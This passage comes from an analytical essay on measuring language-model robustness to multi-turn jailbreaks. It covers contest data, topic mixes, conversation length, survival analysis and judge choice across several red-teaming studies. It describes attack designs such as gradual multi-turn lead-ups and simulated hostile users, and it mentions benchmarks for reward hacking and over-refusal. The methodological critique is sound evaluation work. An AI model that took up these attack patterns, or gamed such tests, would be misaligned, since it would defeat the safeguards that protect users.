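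Prizes could encourage participants to change the subject if they thought it would help. The attacker who asked Llama 3 about sheep in New Zealand between attempts had a similar motive. But a participant who gets the model to produce the assigned behaviour has no reason to continue and see how it handles an unrelated request. Contest conversations therefore tend to end with the attack, a limit shared by most prewritten test sets.

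Outsiders may also find it hard to study the conversations. NIST has said that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation would receive data from one Gray Swan competition, including participants' strategies. Gray Swan keeps its benchmarks' test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents anyone else from checking how often the attacks repeat or whether they ever leave their topic.

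### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan publishes results from its tests in the tracker, which had reports on 78 models by early December 2026. It covers nine risk areas:

- **Catastrophic risks:** chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control
- **General risks:** security, data protection, harmful content, human–AI interaction and bias

Two of its 17 benchmarks measure how often attackers can get help with chemical or biological weapons. A third measures reward hacking, which here means cheating to complete an ordinary task. The table gives results for three models from November 2026, and lower figures are better.

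| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The two misuse benchmarks include both single-turn and multi-turn attacks, and each headline figure is the chance that one attempt succeeds. Because each figure combines both types, it would not show if a model resisted almost every single-turn attack but did badly in longer conversations.

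In the newest contest, which ran from 16 to 27 November 2026, GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest of 24 models to defeat, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, at 11.4%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need an average of about 333 attempts to defeat GPT-6.1 Terra and about nine to defeat Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Success rates depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. One set of totals from Gray Swan counts each user message as an attempt and gives a success rate of 2.8% over 5.7 million messages. If each message succeeded independently at that rate, about 11% of four-exchange conversations and 25% of ten-exchange conversations would include at least one success. Crowdworkers rated about 35% of their attacks on Anthropic's 2022 assistants as successes, but they were rating whole conversations, so comparing 2.8% with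 35% would greatly exaggerate how much models have improved.

In the same totals, success was spread unevenly among the 4,508 participants. About three-quarters never succeeded, while the other 1,179 averaged 133 successes each.

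## What a single-topic design does to a robustness score

The failure rate from a single-topic dataset depends on how many conversations cover each topic and how long they last, and an analyst can partly correct for both. The rate also reflects only how the model handles each topic in a fresh conversation. An analyst cannot adjust it for the effect of one topic on the next, because the dataset has no multi-topic conversations.

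### The mix of topics

Suppose the library from the earlier example adds two rules. Besides keeping endings secret, its model must not disclose what people have borrowed or give out staff members' home phone numbers. The table shows failure rates for two versions of the model and two possible mixes of topics. All the numbers are invented.

| Topic | Model A fails | Model B fails | Share in mix 1 | Share in mix 2 |
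|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowing records | 2% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| Phone numbers | 10% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Endings of novels | 30% | 20% | 10% | 50% |

The overall failure rate F is the sum of the rates by topic, f, each multiplied by the topic's share of the conversations, w:

$$F = \sum_{k} w_k f_k$$

For model A, mix 1 gives 0.7 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 6.4%, and mix 2 gives 18.4%, even though the model is the same. The mix can also change which model does better. Model B is worse than A on mix 1, at 8.2%, but better on mix 2, at 14.2%.

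Chouldechova and colleagues argue that researchers should state which population of harmful goals their success rate is meant to describe. Otherwise, two datasets with different mixes measure different things, and larger samples won't make the results comparable. One evaluation they examined had 160 supposedly harmful questions, ten in each of 16 categories. In some categories, 80% to 94% of the questions counted as successes without any attack, partly because some were harmless, such as a request for tips on using dating apps. With equal weights, a category at 94% adds almost six percentage points to the overall rate.

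Success seems to vary by topic in Anthropic's dataset. Ganguli and colleagues found that attempts to get advice on committing violence tended to succeed more often than attempts to get offensive language. A few dozen people wrote most of the attacks, so the overall success rate could have been different if they had chosen other topics.

Single-topic conversations make this problem easier to correct. If each conversation has one topic label, an analyst can calculate the failure rate for each topic and apply whatever weights suit the purpose. If a multi-topic dialogue has only a single verdict, the analyst can't tell which topic caused a failure.

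Reweighting by topic needs enough labelled conversations for each topic. An even split of the 742 tagged conversations in Anthropic's public files over 20 topics would give about 37 each. If the true success rate for a topic were 35%, the standard error would be 7.8 percentage points. Reweighted rates also apply only to conversations of similar length, since Song and colleagues found that the effect of adding turns varies by harm category.

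### The length of the conversation

If each of n exchanges has the same independent risk p of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a conversation is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 5%, for example, that chance would be 18.5% over four exchanges and 64.2% over twenty, even though the model is equally safe at every exchange.

Anthropic's workers chose between two replies in each exchange, so a four-exchange conversation produced eight replies. If each reply had an independent 5% chance of being harmful, 33.7% of conversations would include at least one harmful reply. A later test that drew only one reply per exchange would make the same model look much safer.

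Scores based on the worst reply also fall as conversations get longer. If the harmlessness scores of a model's replies are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of four scores is on average 1.03 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of twenty is 1.87 below it.

Ganguli and colleagues got similar results from mean and lowest scores, which is reassuring about their comparisons between models. But most of their conversations were short, and in a conversation with one exchange, the mean and the minimum are the same. They also assigned workers to models at random, so the models probably had conversations of similar length. The choice between mean and minimum would matter much more when comparing four-exchange conversations with twenty-exchange ones.

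Using the formula to predict the results of long conversations from short ones is risky, because real failures aren't independent. In another invented example, two models both give a harmful reply in 5% of first exchanges. The first has a 5% chance of failing at every exchange, whoever the attacker is. The second never fails with nine attackers out of ten, but has a 50% chance of failing at each exchange with the tenth.

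| | After 1 exchange | After 4 exchanges | After 20 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk with every attacker | 5% | 18.5% | 64.2% |
| All the risk with one attacker in ten | 5% | 9.4% | 10.0% |

Chouldechova and colleagues saw this kind of difference when they tested 100 harmful prompts on two Llama 2 models. They used 49 settings, most of which varied how randomly the model chose its words, and drew 49 replies per prompt in each setting. The chance that any one reply was harmful stayed at about 20% except in the most random settings, but the chance of at least one harmful reply in 49 rose as the replies became more random. Many prompts that had almost never worked now had a small chance on each try, which was often enough to produce a harmful reply within 49 tries. Other prompts became less likely to work, so the average hardly changed.

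Single-topic tests may also understate the value of long conversations. In *Exploring Straightforward Conversational Red-Teaming* (2024), Mixtral played both attacker and target, and turns after the third or fourth added little harm. The paper recommends moderately brief dialogues. That advice is reasonable for an attacker with one goal, who may have run out of ideas by then, but it may not apply to a conversation that moves on to a second goal at the fifth exchange.

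### When one topic follows another

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model fails on 10% of conversations about topic A and 20% of conversations about topic B. If the topics don't affect each other, and each gets as many exchanges as before, a conversation that covers both should fail with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%. If researchers observed 40% instead, combining the topics would have added 12 percentage points. Researchers can't measure this effect with single-topic data because none of the conversations cover both topics.

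The observed rate can differ from 28%, the rate expected if failures on the two topics were independent, even when neither topic changes the model's behaviour on the other. The same attackers might succeed on both topics, which would concentrate the failures in fewer conversations. If the individual rates stay at 10% for A and 20% for B, the combined rate can range from 20%, if every failure on A comes with a failure on B, to 30%, if the two never occur together. An observed 22% could therefore come from overlap alone. At 40%, the model must be failing more often on at least one topic than it did when the topics were separate.

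Looking at the second topic directly is more informative. If the model still fails on A 10% of the time when A comes first, a combined failure rate of 40% means that it fails on B in a third of the conversations where it handled A safely, compared with 20% when B is the only topic. As with the joined CoSafe dialogues suggested earlier, researchers would also need a control with a harmless first topic of the same length.

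Resisting A could also make the model more careful. If its failure rate on B then fell to 5%, the combined rate would be 14.5%, and a score that assumed independence would make the model look less safe than it was.

Some evidence links early refusals to later safety, at least within a single attack. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025), attacks on six models succeeded 54.7% of the time on average after five turns, but only 6.6% of the time when the model's first reply was a refusal. The paper attributes this to the refusal staying in context. But models are more likely to refuse obviously harmful requests, and those may be harder to get answered at any turn, so the 48-point gap probably overstates the effect of the refusal itself.

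### Tracking failures through a conversation

For longer dialogues, it helps to know when a model failed as well as whether it did. One way to show this is the safe-response rate at each exchange. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) similarly reported average safety scores over five rounds of dialogue, and the scores of four of its six models fell with every round. It also measured a "flipping rate", the share of conversations in which the model's replies went from safe to unsafe. This rate is useful for studying gradual attacks, but it leaves out conversations in which the model gives a harmful reply straight away, with no earlier safe reply to flip from.

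The attacker in that study was a language model trained to imitate the crowdworkers in Anthropic's dataset, who were told in 2021 and 2022 to keep to one topic. It learned from all 38,961 conversations, so it probably learned to keep to one topic too.

Conversations of different lengths create another difficulty, because one that ends safely after two exchanges doesn't show how the model would have done at the fourth. Medical researchers use survival analysis to handle the same problem when patients leave a study early. The *hazard* at an exchange is the share of conversations that fail there, out of those that reached it without failing. *Survival* is the estimated chance that a conversation gets through that exchange without having failed at any point. A conversation that ends without a failure is *right-censored*, meaning it counts towards the estimate only until it ends.

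Here is an invented set of 100 conversations with the library model:

| Exchange | Conversations still running | Fail here | End safely here | Hazard | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 15 | 5% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 80 | 4 | 26 | 5% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 50 | 5 | 15 | 10% | 81.2% |
| 4 | 30 | 6 | 24 | 20% | 65.0% |

Each survival figure is the previous one multiplied by one minus the hazard. In symbols, if n_i conversations are still running at exchange i and d_i of them fail there, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of survival through exchange t is

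$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Of the 100 conversations, 20 failed, but the estimated failure rate by the fourth exchange is 35%. The raw rate of 20% is lower because most conversations ended before the fourth exchange, which had the highest hazard.

The estimate assumes that conversations that end early would have gone like the rest had they continued. This is doubtful when people can stop whenever they like, since someone who gives up after two exchanges may have been making no progress. Prewritten tests avoid this problem by fixing the length in advance, although the longer dialogues in a set may still contain harder attacks.

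*SaFeR-Steer* plots survival curves of this kind for STEER, whose dialogues have up to ten exchanges. A judge scores each reply from −3 to 3, and a dialogue fails at the first reply that scores below 2. Under the judge's instructions, a bare refusal scores 0 or 1, so some unhelpful but harmless replies count as safety failures.

The main result holds under all three rules for which scores count as failures. If only negative scores count as failures, estimated survival through ten exchanges is 9% for the original model and 80% for the version with multi-turn safety training. With the default rule, the figures are 4% and 71%. If only a perfect 3 counts as safe, they are 2% and 42%.

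The same paper reports several measures for the same dialogues, which shows how much the choice matters. These are the results for the larger of its two main models, averaged over the five parts of the test set:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| At least one unsafe reply | 67.9% | 28.2% |
| Every reply safe and helpful | 28.5% | 61.3% |
| Final reply fails | 44.3% | 3.4% |
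| Average score of the worst reply (−3 to 3) | −0.62 | 1.54 |
| Estimated survival through eight exchanges | 12.9% | 71.2% |

Training cut failures by a factor of 13 when only the final reply was judged, but by a factor of 2.4 when any unsafe reply in the dialogue counted as a failure. More than a quarter of the trained model's dialogues still contained an unsafe reply, though the last reply was rarely unsafe.

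An average over replies can be strict too, depending on the threshold. The main pass rate in *SaFeR-Steer* requires an average safety score of at least 2.8 out of 3. In a ten-exchange dialogue, one harmful reply scoring −1 lowers the average to at most 2.6, so the dialogue fails. The paper also tries a threshold of 2.6, which that dialogue would meet if the other nine replies all scored 3.

Later messages in STEER tend to carry stronger and better-hidden attacks, as the paper acknowledges, so a falling survival curve doesn't show that length itself weakens a model. The dialogues also build towards one goal, so even with better measures of failure, STEER doesn't test how changes of topic affect a model.

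Survival analysis can account for changes within a conversation. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, used it to study when nine models abandoned a correct answer under up to eight challenging follow-up messages. They measured how much each message differed in meaning from the one before, using one minus the cosine similarity of the two. A sudden shift in meaning sharply raised the risk of failure, but a large total shift over the whole conversation was associated with a lower risk.

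The second result may partly reflect how long each conversation lasted. Some of the study's statistical models use a single summary of these differences per conversation, and a conversation that fails early has less time to build up a large total. The study also measured factual consistency, not harm, and the follow-ups all challenged the same answer, so they probably differed more in tone and tactics than in subject.

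A test with real topic changes could use the same method but count exchanges both from the start of the conversation and from the last topic change. If a model fails mostly right after a topic change, its failures would cluster at low values of the second count.

### The missing comparison

Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, put unrelated harmful requests into the same conversation. They attacked 15 models with 320 questions from HarmBench, then followed each with an unrelated harmful question, using ten different follow-ups per original. The follow-up had no attack of its own, but the first question, the attack and the model's reply stayed in context.

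Depending on the attack method, an average of 9% to 12% of the questions across the models drew no harmful answer in the first exchange but drew one at least once as a follow-up. Yang and colleagues call this a free gain for the attacker. But each question came up about ten times as a follow-up. If a question had an independent 1% chance of working each time, ten tries would give it a 9.6% chance of working at least once, without any help from the earlier topic. The researchers didn't ask the follow-up questions in fresh conversations, so there is no baseline.

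Their tables do allow one more informative comparison. The follow-ups were sampled from the same pool whether or not the first attack worked, so they should be about equally difficult in both cases. For one of the attack methods, and assuming that the published shares refer to all the two-exchange conversations, the figures work out as follows:

| Model | First attack succeeds | Harmful second reply after a success | Harmful second reply after a failure |
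|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.6% | 67% | 8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.3% | 21% | 9% |
| Vicuna 7B | 61.9% | 15% | 19% |
| Zephyr 7B | 68.8% | 60% | 79% |

For the first two models, a successful attack on one topic was followed by many more failures on the next, while the other two showed the reverse pattern. The 67% figure for Claude is based on only about 18 successful first attacks, and all of these models date from 2024 or earlier. A failed attack also wasn't necessarily a refusal, since the attack text may have confused the model. Even so, the table gives little reason to expect an earlier topic to affect every model in the same way.

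Newer models also differ. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave nine models the same 60 requests, both in fresh conversations and after other exchanges, and measured how often each one answered. Each request asked for an opinion that models often decline to give, such as which institution of a certain type deserves a particular criticism.

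When a model had just refused a request on an unrelated topic, its answer rate rose by 16.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 and 10.7 for Claude Opus 4.5. The rate fell significantly for five other models, by 11.8 to 30.5 points. The largest fall, 30.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, exceeds that model's 29.8% answer rate in the main results, so it was presumably measured against a separate baseline.

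All nine models answered a request more often after refusing a more extreme version of it than after refusing an unrelated request, by 0.7 to 22.8 points. But in the first case the user both stays on the same topic and backs down to a milder request, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

A harmless question on the same topic lowered the answer rate for every model, by 17.8 points on average. Jordan points out that the experiment has no condition with a harmless question on an unrelated topic, which would help separate the effect of changing the subject from the effect of a refusal. The requests were also much milder than those in red-teaming datasets. With ordinary refused requests from public benchmarks, no model showed a significant gain after refusing a larger request.

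A brief literature search found no study that collected the same kinds of attack with and without a one-topic rule, so the size and direction of the rule's effect on a robustness score are unmeasured. A direct test would randomly assign attackers to work with or without the rule, using the same models, pay and number of exchanges. It would also need a topic label and a safety verdict for every reply, because attackers without the rule might choose different topics as well as combine them.

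A narrower experiment with fixed pairs of topics would be easier to interpret. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures on the second topic from 20% to 33%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 170 conversations with the earlier topic and 170 without it. Detecting a rise from 20% to 23% would take about 2,900 of each. Twenty topics make 380 ordered pairs, so even at 170 conversations per pair, testing them all would take about 65,000 multi-topic dialogues, more than one and a half times the size of Anthropic's dataset. A random sample of pairs would need far fewer dialogues and could estimate the average effect, but that average might be near zero even if some pairs had large effects in opposite directions.

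## Experiments that vary length and conversation history

Suppose a tester asks the library model who the murderer is in *The Lamp at Harrow Point*. She asks the same question, in the same words, in a new conversation, after three exchanges about the novel, and after three exchanges about the weather. If she repeats this often enough, any consistent difference in how often the model names the gardener must come from what preceded the question. Comparing the two longer conversations would also separate the effect of subject from that of length.

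Published comparisons usually change more than the conversation history. Some reword the request when they lengthen the conversation, and others add an attack tactic to the longer version only. CoSafe and SafeMT at least score only the reply to the final request, so a longer conversation doesn't give the model more chances to fail.

### One question, with and without a lead-up

Yu and colleagues gave five small open models 1,400 harmful questions, first on their own and then in their three-exchange CoSafe versions. A classifier labelled each question and answer as harmful or harmless.

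| Model | Harmful replies, question alone | Harmful replies, CoSafe version | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 34.7% | 53.5% | +18.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.5% | 39.4% | +24.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.9% | 11.0% | −23.9 |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 7.4% | 13.5% | +6.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 16.6% | 15.3% | −1.3 |

The harmful share rises by about five points on average, but hardly any of the models are close to that average. Llama 2 and Llama 3 both change by more than 20 points, in opposite directions. Mistral's change is small enough to be due to chance.

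Yu and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 became safer because it refused more often, and its helpfulness scores fell in most categories. They also point out that earlier conversation gives a model more information, which can help it recognise a harmful request. The effect also varied by subject, with harmful replies becoming more common for discrimination and less common for sexually explicit content.

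However, all five models, including Llama 3, got worse on GPT-4's harmlessness scores. Human annotators agreed with the classifier on more than 85% of a sample of replies, but this is limited support for the classifier, because one that never flags anything will be right 89% of the time if only 11% of replies are harmful.

The comparison also changes the wording of the request, and occasionally its meaning. A simple instruction can have nearly as large an effect as a lead-up. Telling ChatGLM3 to keep its replies safe reduced its harmful replies on CoSafe from 13.5% to 9.1%, a drop of 4.4 points, while the lead-up had added 6.1 points.

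### From one exchange to eight

*SafeMT* varies length more systematically. It tests 17 models that accept images, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on each harmful query alone and at the end of each of the four dialogues written for that query. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies and agreed with human labels 89% of the time on a sample of 150 replies per model. The averages below come from the paper's figures for individual models.

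| Exchanges | Average attack success rate | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (query alone) | 19.0% | 10.7% | 41.4% |
| 2 | 33.2% | 19.1% | 47.2% |
| 4 | 43.7% | 30.2% | 54.1% |
| 6 | 44.7% | 35.3% | 51.5% |
| 8 | 49.1% | 42.2% | 57.1% |

Every model did worse with eight exchanges than with the query alone. More than 80% of the decline had happened by the fourth exchange. Between four and six exchanges, the average worsened by only one point, and five of the models improved slightly.

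The 14-point jump from one exchange to two is the hardest step to interpret, because each dialogue uses one of four attack methods and the plain queries use none. Comparing two exchanges with eight is fairer, since both use those methods. But a longer dialogue can contain more of the harmful questions that one method inserts, and the edited dialogues contain no refusals that might have made a model more careful.

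The choice of queries probably also widened the gap. From older datasets, the researchers took queries that three models had "successfully intercepted", which presumably means refused. Two of those models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, were also among the 17 tested. Choosing queries that models refuse when asked alone lowers the single-query rate and leaves more room for a rise. Rewording these queries might have raised the rate even without extra exchanges.

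The results also depend on what counts as unsafe. The judge counted a reply about health, money or law as unsafe unless it said it was not professional advice and urged caution. All 17 models had attack success rates above 65% on financial advice. Some of those replies may have been counted as unsafe because they lacked a disclaimer, not because they suggested something dangerous, and a model might be less likely to add a disclaimer late in a friendly conversation. By contrast, satire requests led to fewer unsafe replies in dialogues than as single queries. The paper attributes this to most models writing satire until they detect bias or discrimination.

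For some queries, the attack worked with two and eight exchanges but failed with four and six. The researchers set the models to choose their most likely words, so random variation in the replies is unlikely to explain much of this. The difference more likely comes from the dialogues themselves, since language models wrote a separate one for each length. Testing several dialogues per query at each length would separate the effect of length from that of the writing.

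The paper offers three explanations for the overall rise. Safety training may have less effect as a conversation goes on, models may fail to detect a harmful purpose spread over several innocent-looking messages, or they may copy the cooperative tone of earlier replies. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and removing refusals strengthens the third.

*SafeMT* also combines its five rates into a Safety Index, which is a poor measure of safety in long conversations. The weights in the index's main term shrink exponentially with dialogue length, so the single query gets roughly two-thirds of the weight and the eight-exchange dialogue about 1% or less. Another term lowers the score of models that behave inconsistently across lengths.

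### Harms that looked safe in a single message

For MultiBreak, Song and colleagues compared single messages with conversations of two to six exchanges that pursued the same intents. The conversations succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of exchanges. In the five harm categories where single messages had succeeded least, the success rate of six-exchange conversations was up to 44.8 percentage points higher.

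They conclude that requests which seem harmless in a single message can become effective attacks over several. That may be true, but the comparison exaggerates the effect of length for at least three reasons:

- A different language model wrote the single messages, so the two versions differ in skill and style as well as length.
- The conversations had already passed a test of whether they worked, and the paper describes no such test for the single messages.
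- Categories picked for their low scores tend to score higher on any second measurement, because some of the low scores were partly bad luck.

The selection probably matters most. MultiBreak accepted a conversation only if it succeeded in at least 75% of the combinations of test model and judge. A filter like this can raise the success rate substantially. Suppose a tester writes 1,000 conversations for the library model. A hundred of them have an 80% chance of getting an ending, and the other 900 have a 5% chance, so 12.5% succeed on average. If she keeps only those that succeed once, she will have about 80 strong conversations and 45 weak ones. About 53% of these will succeed when she tries them again, even though the model and the conversations are unchanged.

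A smaller experiment by Song and colleagues gives some idea of what happens without the filter. They had their trained generators turn 50 new harmful requests from another dataset into conversations. This table gives the success rates for one attempt.

| Model | Request alone | 2–6 exchanges | 7–10 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (distilled) | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
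| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

On the finished benchmark, the same three models had attack success rates of 68% to 83% when Llama Guard was the judge and 27% to 63% when GPT-4o-mini was. Selection is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the new requests may also have been harder. But MultiBreak's high rates don't estimate the risk in ordinary conversations, or even the success rate of a typical new attack.

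The rates for new requests also make length look less important. Averaged over the three models, the success rate rose from 10.0% for the request alone to 17.5% for conversations of two to six exchanges, then fell to 16.5% for seven to ten. Each 8% figure is only four successes out of 50, so the size of the initial increase is uncertain. The generators also reworded the requests, which could explain some of that increase.

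### Wording, retries and judges

The way an attack is written can greatly affect its success rate, even when the intents, the judge and the number of attempts stay the same. Song and colleagues compared MultiBreak with two other methods of writing multi-turn attacks, allowing one attempt each. On GPT-4.1-mini, MultiBreak succeeded 71.0% of the time, compared with 38.0% and 49.9% for the other two methods. MultiBreak had the advantage of selection, but the other two methods still differed from each other by about 12 points.

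*M2S* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that when human multi-turn attacks were condensed into one message, their success rate often stayed the same or rose. For those attacks, the content may have mattered more than spreading it over a conversation.

Allowing more attempts can raise an attack's success rate in a way that looks like an effect of length. When Song and colleagues allowed ten attempts instead of one, CoSafe's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 6.3% to 23.8% under Llama Guard, although the conversations were no longer than before. A fair comparison therefore has to give short and long versions the same number of attempts, and it should allow the same effort in writing them. The people who wrote the prompts in Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks had up to half an hour for each attempt, so comparing their success with that of a single automated prompt doesn't separate the effect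 of length from the effects of persistence and skill.

The choice of judge can have a larger effect than any of these. On GPT-5, CoSafe's attack success rate was 0.6% with Llama Guard as the judge and 51.9% with GPT-4o-mini. Changing the judge can also reverse which dataset looks more dangerous. On the distilled DeepSeek model, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks had a success rate of 29.3% and the shorter CoSafe conversations 12.7% under Llama Guard, but the rates were 4.8% and 23.5% under GPT-4o-mini.

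When people labeled a sample of MultiBreak replies from that DeepSeek model, their labels matched Llama Guard's 77% of the time and the GPT-based judge's only 13% of the time. But Llama Guard also flagged 60% of the replies that people considered harmless. If a judge makes errors on this scale, a difference of a few points between short and long conversations means little, especially if the judge makes more errors on one version than the other.

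### Maths and health questions before a test of bias

In the experiments described so far, the turns before the test question were all part of the attack in some way. In *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) used opening turns unrelated to the test question. They wanted to find out whether a model that seems fair in a single exchange also seems fair partway through a conversation, which regulators would need to know before relying on simple tests.

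They had two language models each write 1,000 hostile questions about an unnamed group, then inserted "homosexual" as the group. They placed zero, one, three or five exchanges before each question, either all about maths or all about health. The maths exchanges used school word problems from GSM8K, and the health exchanges used medical questions from MedQuAD, a collection based on US government health websites. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, wrote the answers in all of these exchanges.

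The researchers then gave the conversations to Gemma 2 9B and the smaller Gemma 2 2B. The final instruction was to be creative, with permission to be negative, so the experiment measured how the models respond to encouragement, not how often they would be offensive unprompted. A program called Detoxify scored each sentence of the reply for toxicity, and the reply counted as a failure if any sentence scored above 0.5.

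With no opening, the 2B model looked more discriminatory than the 9B model. After maths or health exchanges, it consistently looked less discriminatory than the 9B model. The size of the effect varied with the subject of the opening, the model under test and the model that wrote the questions. Zollo and colleagues show the rates in a graph but discuss only the ranking in the text. The changed ranking alone doesn't show whether the larger model got worse, the smaller one got better, or both moved in the same direction by different amounts.

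With 1,000 conversations for each subject and length, the standard error of a rate is at most 1.6 percentage points, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a consistent reversal. Several features of the design could have contributed to it:

The 9B model continued a conversation that contained its own answers, while the 2B model continued one that contained another model's answers. The ranking might have been different if the openings had a different author.

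In the printed example, the last maths answer breaks off mid-calculation, and the hostile question follows without a marker for a new user message. According to the paper, the turns were separated properly, so this may be an error in the printed version only. If the real inputs looked like this, the models may have treated the question as part of the assistant's answer.

The researchers tuned the randomness settings separately for each model. Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, was 1.2 for the 9B model and 0.8 for the 2B model. These settings stayed the same at every length, so they can't by themselves cause one model's results to change with length, but a long opening might affect a more random model differently.

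Longer replies have more chances to fail because the score depends on the worst sentence. A few step-by-step maths solutions earlier in the conversation could easily change the length of the model's next reply.

Toxicity scores are also an imperfect measure of discrimination. They may be low for a polite reply that accepts a prejudiced premise and high for a reply that repeats an insult to reject it.

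The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of changing the subject from the effect of added length. Every opening was unrelated to the final question, so there is no equally long conversation on a related subject, such as sexuality and the law, to compare. The difference between the maths and health results suggests that content matters as well as length, but medical questions and answers also differ from maths problems in tone and format.

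The experiment shows that a ranking based on isolated questions can change after a few ordinary exchanges, so single-exchange rankings are doubtful until someone checks them. It tested only two small models from one family, with questions about one group, so it can't show how chat models in general behave. Rankings can also change depending on which model writes the questions. In another experiment in the same paper, four chatbots answered hostile questions about women. Llama 3 8B looked the least fair overall but the fairest on questions written by Mistral 7B.

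### Newer tests with other openings

Jordan's study used much newer models than the comparisons above. All nine were less likely to give a critical opinion after a harmless question on the same topic. The study also controlled the final request more strictly, using identical wording in every condition, and included ten tries per request. Two judges from other model families saw only the final request and reply, so the earlier conversation couldn't influence their verdicts.

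After the harmless question, GPT-5 mini's answer rate fell from 46.0% to 11.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 24.7% to 0.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol still answered 41.0% of the requests, down from 58.8%. Opus 4.8 had the smallest fall, from 3.7% to 0%.

In *SafeMT*, by contrast, longer conversations usually made models more compliant. However, the requests in Jordan's study were much milder, and the opening contained no attack tactic. The models also wrote their own, unedited replies to the opening question. A model that has just given a careful factual answer may be more reluctant to follow it with an unsupported accusation, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

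The study also handled selection better. Jordan kept only requests that Opus 5 had refused at least once in four tries, which would make its initial answer rate artificially low. But the main experiment measured that rate again in new conversations, so the chance refusals that got some requests into the set did not count towards the baseline.

Unrelated text can change refusals too, even when it isn't conversation. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four AI agents harmful tasks to carry out with simulated tools, along with up to 200,000 tokens of extra text, as much as about 270 average exchanges in WildChat. The extra text was random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia articles related to the task or descriptions of other tasks. A language model judged whether the agent had refused, and separate rules scored how much of the task the agent had completed.

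In tests that put 200,000 random tokens after the harmful task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while GPT-5's stayed very high. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell to about 10% according to the paper's summary, but by half according to its results section. The tests didn't measure the effect of an unrelated opening.

Fewer refusals didn't necessarily mean more harm, because by 200,000 tokens Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, so some of its apparent refusals may have resulted from this loss of ability. Hadeliya and colleagues also suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of them.

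GPT-4.1-nano completed more of the harmful tasks when the extra text was unrelated fiction than when it was related Wikipedia articles, and fewer still when it was random tokens. Grok 4 Fast showed no such pattern. To keep the tasks from being too difficult, the researchers used only the easiest version of each, with detailed instructions and a hint about which tool to use first.

One test in *ALTSTEER* (2026) measured an internal signal associated with refusal instead of the model's replies. It put a harmless, related question and its answer before harmful requests from two public datasets. The signal was active for 89.5% of the requests, compared with 93.0% when they stood alone. The difference is small, and the signal doesn't measure how often the model would have given a harmful reply.

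*Beyond Continuity* (2026) tests whether ten models can tell when a user has changed topic and which earlier messages are still relevant. It is not a safety test, but the kind of error it measures could matter for safety, because a model has to notice a change of topic to respond to it sensibly. If the library model treats a question about opening hours as part of an earlier attempt to learn an ending, it may refuse for no good reason. It could also carry over a permission that applied only to the earlier topic.

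In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that changing the earlier history can alter a model's reply to an unchanged final request. In most long conversations, though, the user's requests change along with the history. Salmani and Lewis, whose simulated users keep pressing after a refusal, say their results don't show that accumulated context is the only cause of declining safety.

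## Long conversations with simulated users

Human attackers are expensive, and prewritten messages can't adapt to the tested model's replies. A simulated user avoids both problems. For instance, a researcher could attack the library model by instructing a second language model to play a visitor who wants to know who the murderer is in *The Lamp at Harrow Point* and keeps trying after a refusal. The second model writes an opening message, and the library model replies. A short program then sends the simulated user the conversation so far and prompts it for the next message. This can continue until the conversation is too long for either model to process.

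Salmani and Lewis generated 15,000 conversations of 51 exchanges each by running open models on local computers. At the rate per exchange that Anthropic paid its crowdworkers, each conversation would have cost $19 to $24 in wages, and the full set roughly $290,000 to $360,000. Using models also meant that nobody had to spend weeks writing requests for dangerous information.

### Eight exchanges with an early chatbot

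Perez and colleagues, whose dialogues ran to eight exchanges, used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, on both sides. One copy played a chatbot and the other played the user. They tried three ways of making the user hostile:

- They told Gopher that the user was subtly trying to provoke toxic replies without being too toxic in return.
- They gave it the same description but took the opening message from a large pool of machine-written questions.
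- They also showed it two sample dialogues from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, picked from the 85 in which the chatbot had given at least seven offensive replies.

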